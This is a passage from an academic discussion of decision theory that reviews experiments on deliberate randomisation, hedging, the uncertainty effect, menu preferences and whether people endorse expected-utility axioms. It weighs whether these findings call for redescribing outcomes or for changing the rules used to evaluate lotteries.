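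There is good evidence that the students weren't just careless. Nearly all the inconsistent answers came on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. When one lottery stochastically dominated the other, nobody picked the worse one in the consecutive rounds. On the hard questions, the median student took seven seconds over the first of three consecutive answers and two seconds over each of the others, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. This looks more like carrying out a plan than deciding again. In a questionnaire afterwards, students who had varied their consecutive answers explained why. Two coders classified the explanations of 52 of these students the same way, and 41 of the 52 indicated that they had varied their answers on purpose.

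About 70 percent of the students who deliberately gave different answers mentioned hedging, diversification or the riskiness of the options. One wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options". Someone who splits her savings between two funds gets part of each fund's result, but a student who answers A once and B once gets all of A's result or all of B's, because only one answer counts. Some of these students may therefore have diversified on purpose in a situation where it doesn't help. If so, a theorist who added "having hedged" to their outcomes would misdescribe them, because they wanted more tokens rather than hedging for its own sake.

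Agranov and Ortoleva favour a theory in which hedging of this kind makes sense. The agent has several utility functions for money. For each function, she works out how much cash would be as good as the lottery, and she values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts.

Suppose lottery A pays $4 or $20 with equal probability, and lottery B pays $10 with 90 percent probability and otherwise nothing. Under one of her utility functions, each of the first four dollars matters ten times as much as any later dollar. Under the other, each of the first ten dollars matters ten times as much as any later dollar.

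| Option | Cash value if the first $4 matter most | Cash value if dollars past $10 matter little | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $12.00 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| B | $5.40 | $9.00 | $5.40 |
| Even chance of A or B | $8.70 | $8.25 | $8.25 |

She prefers the even chance to either lottery because each makes up for the other's weakness. This preference violates independence without adding anything to the outcomes. Like Buchak's theory, this theory changes the rule for evaluating lotteries. But Buchak's rule belongs to a family that, as *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) points out, can't produce this preference if the agent is pessimistic. The theory also predicts that people who vary their answers will tend to make Allais's choices. The students showed this tendency, but the correlation was only about 0.2.

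Indecision may also explain why people randomize. A student with a gap in her preferences between two lotteries may vary her answers and even pay for a coin toss. Agranov and Ortoleva accept in their 2022 overview that a taste for mixing can be read as a sign of incomplete preferences. But they also describe an experiment by Yudistira Permana in which people could choose an option labelled "I am not sure what to choose" and get a random draw between the alternatives. They chose it less than 10 percent of the time. People who toss coins because they are undecided might be expected to choose it more often, unless they dislike admitting their indecision.

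The basic finding has held up. Half of 26 Caltech students, who are unusually good at mathematics, varied their answers when they could win up to $45. In *Beyond Noise*, Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025) replicated the original result and found that neither the difficulty of the task nor the mental effort it required could explain it. People varied their answers more when prominent features of the lotteries, such as the chances of the best and worst prizes, pointed in different directions. This pattern fits both an agent with two utility functions and an undecided one.

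Agranov and Ortoleva also acknowledge that their inference assumes a person's tastes stay the same from one answer to the next. If tastes could shift every few seconds, the varied answers wouldn't show any wish to randomise. The coin is better evidence, since someone who maximises expected utility at the moment of choosing would never pay for it, however much her tastes changed, but fewer than a third of the students ever paid for it.

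Even people who want to randomise may not value randomness itself. According to the 2022 overview, early results suggest that people who like to randomise when they stand to gain dislike it when they stand to lose. A general taste for randomness would apply to both gains and losses.

### Machina's mother in the laboratory

Bin Miao and Songfa Zhong tested Machina's example directly in 2018. Each participant considered two ways to divide money between herself and an anonymous recipient, and could either choose one or set the probability of each. About half preferred a mixture, according to Agranov and Ortoleva's overview.

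Suppose the choice is whether she or the recipient gets $20, with the other getting nothing. If she cares only about who ends up with what, she gains nothing from a lottery between the two, even if she hates inequality, because both divisions are equally unequal. To explain a preference for the lottery, we would have to include the procedure in the outcomes, as with the mother, so that "I got the $20 after we both had a chance" is better than "I took the $20".

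But some of these people might have mixed for the same reason as the students in Los Angeles, whose choices affected nobody else. An experiment by Alvaro Sandroni, Sandra Ludwig and Philipp Kircher, also described in the overview, helps to test this. Participants could take €7.50 and leave the other person nothing, take €5 each, or toss a coin to choose between the two. About a third chose the coin. Only 6 percent did when they were choosing between money and a mug for themselves. If people used the coin because they were undecided or enjoyed tossing it, they should have used it more often when choosing between the money and the mug.

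This suggests that the other person's presence matters, though not necessarily because participants care about fairness. The toss also gives the participant a chance of getting €7.50 without openly taking it. The outcome we should add might therefore be "I got more, but only by luck", which would reflect a wish to look or feel decent rather than to give the other person a fair chance.

Agranov and Ortoleva's own results suggest the opposite. They asked 57 students to choose three times in a row between $13 each for themselves and two others, and $17 for themselves with $27 and $1 for the others. Forty-two percent varied their answers. In another group, who chose between payments to themselves at different dates, 34 percent did so, which was not a statistically significant difference. The method may explain the conflict, since giving different answers is less conspicuous than asking for a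 coin.

An experimenter could test this more sharply by offering participants another toss after the first, as Benjamin requested. Participants who wanted a fair procedure have had one and should refuse, as Machina's mother did, while those who were hoping to avoid a decision might be just as uncomfortable with the result and accept.

People may also randomise when more is at stake. A German clearinghouse for university places required applicants to submit several rankings at the same time, although only one, chosen at random, would count. The overview reports that 14 percent of applicants submitted conflicting rankings, with no strategic reason to do so. These applicants may have wanted to randomise, or they may not have understood that only one ranking would count.

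### A lottery worth less than its worst prize

Someone who dislikes gambling enough might value a lottery below the worst thing she could win. Gneezy, List and Wu (2006) reported this result in *The Uncertainty Effect*, from experiments with more than 1,000 participants. In one comparison, which Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2016) quote in *When Risk is Weird*, people would pay an average of $26.10 for a $50 gift card from a bookshop, but only $16.12 for an even chance of a $50 or a $100 card.

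Almost every theory of choice under risk rules this out, including expected utility theory and Buchak's alternative. To fit the figures, we could subtract a penalty from the value of any gamble. The penalty would have to be at least $10, and about $23 if a $100 card is worth twice as much as a $50 card. Or we could count how someone got a card as part of the outcome, so that a card won in a lottery is worth much less than the same card bought in a shop.

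Before doing either, we should check that people understood the offer. Rydval, Ortmann and colleagues (2009), in *How certain is the uncertainty effect?*, repeated three of the pricing tasks with a physical lottery instead of a verbal description, and gave full information about the goods. In all three, people offered more for the lottery than other people offered for its worse prize. Ahler and Sood (2023), in *Is an Uncertain Prospect Less Preferred Than Its Worst Possible Outcome?*, replicated the effect in two larger and more representative surveys, but with qualifications. One concerns adding a phrase that makes clear people will get at least the worse prize. So misunderstanding may explain part of the effect.

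In *The Uncertain Value of Uncertainty*, Moon and Nelson (2015) found across seven studies that the effect appears when people name a price, but not with other measures of preference. The pricing tasks also compare one group's offers with another's, so they don't show that any individual violates dominance.

Simonsohn replicated the effect in *Direct-Risk-Aversion* (2008) and attributed it to a plain distaste for uncertainty. He and Mislavsky later noticed that the lotteries in these studies also differed from the sure cards in another way, since shops don't usually ask customers to buy a coin toss or pay to open a locked box. They call a transaction "weird" if it has unexplained features, and they suspected that people were paying less because of the weirdness rather than the uncertainty.

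They tested this by making transactions strange without making them risky. In one online study with 403 people, some participants priced a $50 card on its own. Others priced a token they could exchange for a known card, or for their choice of two cards. For a final group, the cashier would flip the token to decide which of the two cards they got. Over the first three studies, people offered about $28 for a known card that came through a token or a locked box, and about $26 when they didn't know which card they would get. In the two studies that also offered the cards outright, people offered about $39 for the card they liked less. Most of the drop in price came from the strange procedure, and little or none from the risk.

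Their final study used real money. Of 219 participants in a university laboratory, one in twenty received $100 to spend on the purchase.

| What the participant could buy | Average highest price |
|---|---|
| A $50 card | $38.70 |
| The right to open a locked box and take a $50 card | about $30.50 |
| The right to open a locked box and take either a $50 or a $100 card, unseen | $39.24 |

The risky locked box was worth about $9 more than the other one. If a $100 card is worth twice as much as a $50 card, someone with no dislike of risk would have offered about $46, so any dislike of risk was mild.

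The experiments do not include a transaction that is risky but not weird, a condition that would complete the argument. Mislavsky and Simonsohn acknowledge this and explain that it is hard to arrange because, where risk is normal, as with shares, the riskless version looks suspicious. People they surveyed rated a coin toss that paid $50 on either side as weirder than a toss with two different prizes.

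If the explanation is right, we may not need to add anything to the outcomes. Sen's guest stayed at home because she inferred something about the house from an offer of cocaine, and a buyer may infer something about the seller from a locked box. A buyer who suspects a trick thinks the card is less likely to be worth $50, and ordinary expected utility theory then predicts a lower price. Or she may trust the seller but dislike being part of an odd transaction, and that dislike would have to be included in the outcomes. The prices don't show which is true. Either way, these studies give little support to the idea that people dislike lotteries as such.

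### Preferring not to have the choice

There is less evidence about meta-preferences. In *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices*, Toussaert (2018) looked for people like Gul and Pesendorfer's diner by giving participants a tedious task and tempting them with a story they could read while doing it.

First, participants ranked menus that did or didn't give access to the story. The participants of interest preferred not to have access, even though they expected that they wouldn't read the story if they had it. Toussaert used a random mechanism to decide whether each participant's preference took effect, so some who had wanted no access got it anyway and their prediction could be checked.

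Between a quarter and a third of participants fitted the description. Almost all of those who then faced the story resisted it, as they had expected to.

Such people are hard to explain in the older account, which treats temptation as a later self with different preferences. Someone who correctly expects to resist doesn't need to protect herself from a later self, so in that account she would have no reason to remove the story. Her ranking makes sense if working with no story on offer is better than working after resisting the story.

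The check on behaviour also suggests that these participants hadn't removed the story out of an exaggerated fear of giving in, since they had predicted their behaviour correctly. Indecision wouldn't produce a preference for the shorter menu in particular. But the result doesn't show that resisting was unpleasant. A participant might expect the story to distract her and make her do the task badly. That would be an ordinary reason to prefer the shorter menu, and we would only need to include her performance in the outcomes to account for it.

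A preference for a shorter menu also doesn't show that someone wishes she were less easily tempted. A participant may prefer not to have the story nearby and still not mind that stories tempt her. To find out whether she minds, the experimenter would have to offer to make stories less tempting to her instead of offering to remove the story from the menu.

### Asking people which axioms they want to follow

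Other experiments test preferences about preferences more directly. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, published in 2022, the economists Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck asked participants which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, with payments that gave them a reason to answer honestly. The participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choices that conflicted with an axiom they had selected. Many wanted to follow the standard axioms, and many revised their choices to do so.

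Someone who wants their choices to be transitive has a preference about their preferences as a whole. Di Tillio had to leave out preferences of this kind to make his hierarchy close, but people seem to have them without much trouble.

The revisions are useful evidence about redescription. Suppose a theorist explains someone's Allais choices by adding regret to her outcomes. If she would feel that regret, a reminder of the axiom gives her no reason to change her answer. If she changes it and says she made a mistake, the theorist was probably wrong to add regret, and her original choices were irrational for her by Gilboa's test.

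In an earlier experiment, however, most students who violated the sure-thing principle violated it again when they chose a second time, after reading arguments for and against following it. The psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave the students the choices that Allais and Ellsberg had devised, and reported the results in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974).

The two experiments' results may differ because people had different things in mind when they judged the axiom. Slovic and Tversky's students read a defence of the choices that break it, which could have reminded them of how they would feel after losing a sure million. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants first considered each axiom as a general rule. A rule can seem obviously right until someone describes a case where following it has a bad result, so people may approve too readily of rules stated in the abstract. But a student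 who keeps her first answer may not have understood the argument against it, or may just dislike backing down.

People also revise their answers for more than one reason. When an experimenter presents two answers as conflicting, some people will change one to be agreeable. Others may have had no definite view before and form a preference on the spot. In that case they aren't correcting a mistake, because their first answer didn't misreport a preference.

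We could learn more by asking people, before they choose again, to explain the principle and say what they would feel after each result. If a student understands the principle, knows that she would regret refusing the million, and keeps her choices, we have a reason to include regret in her outcomes. We have a reason to leave it out if she changes her choices after the exercise.
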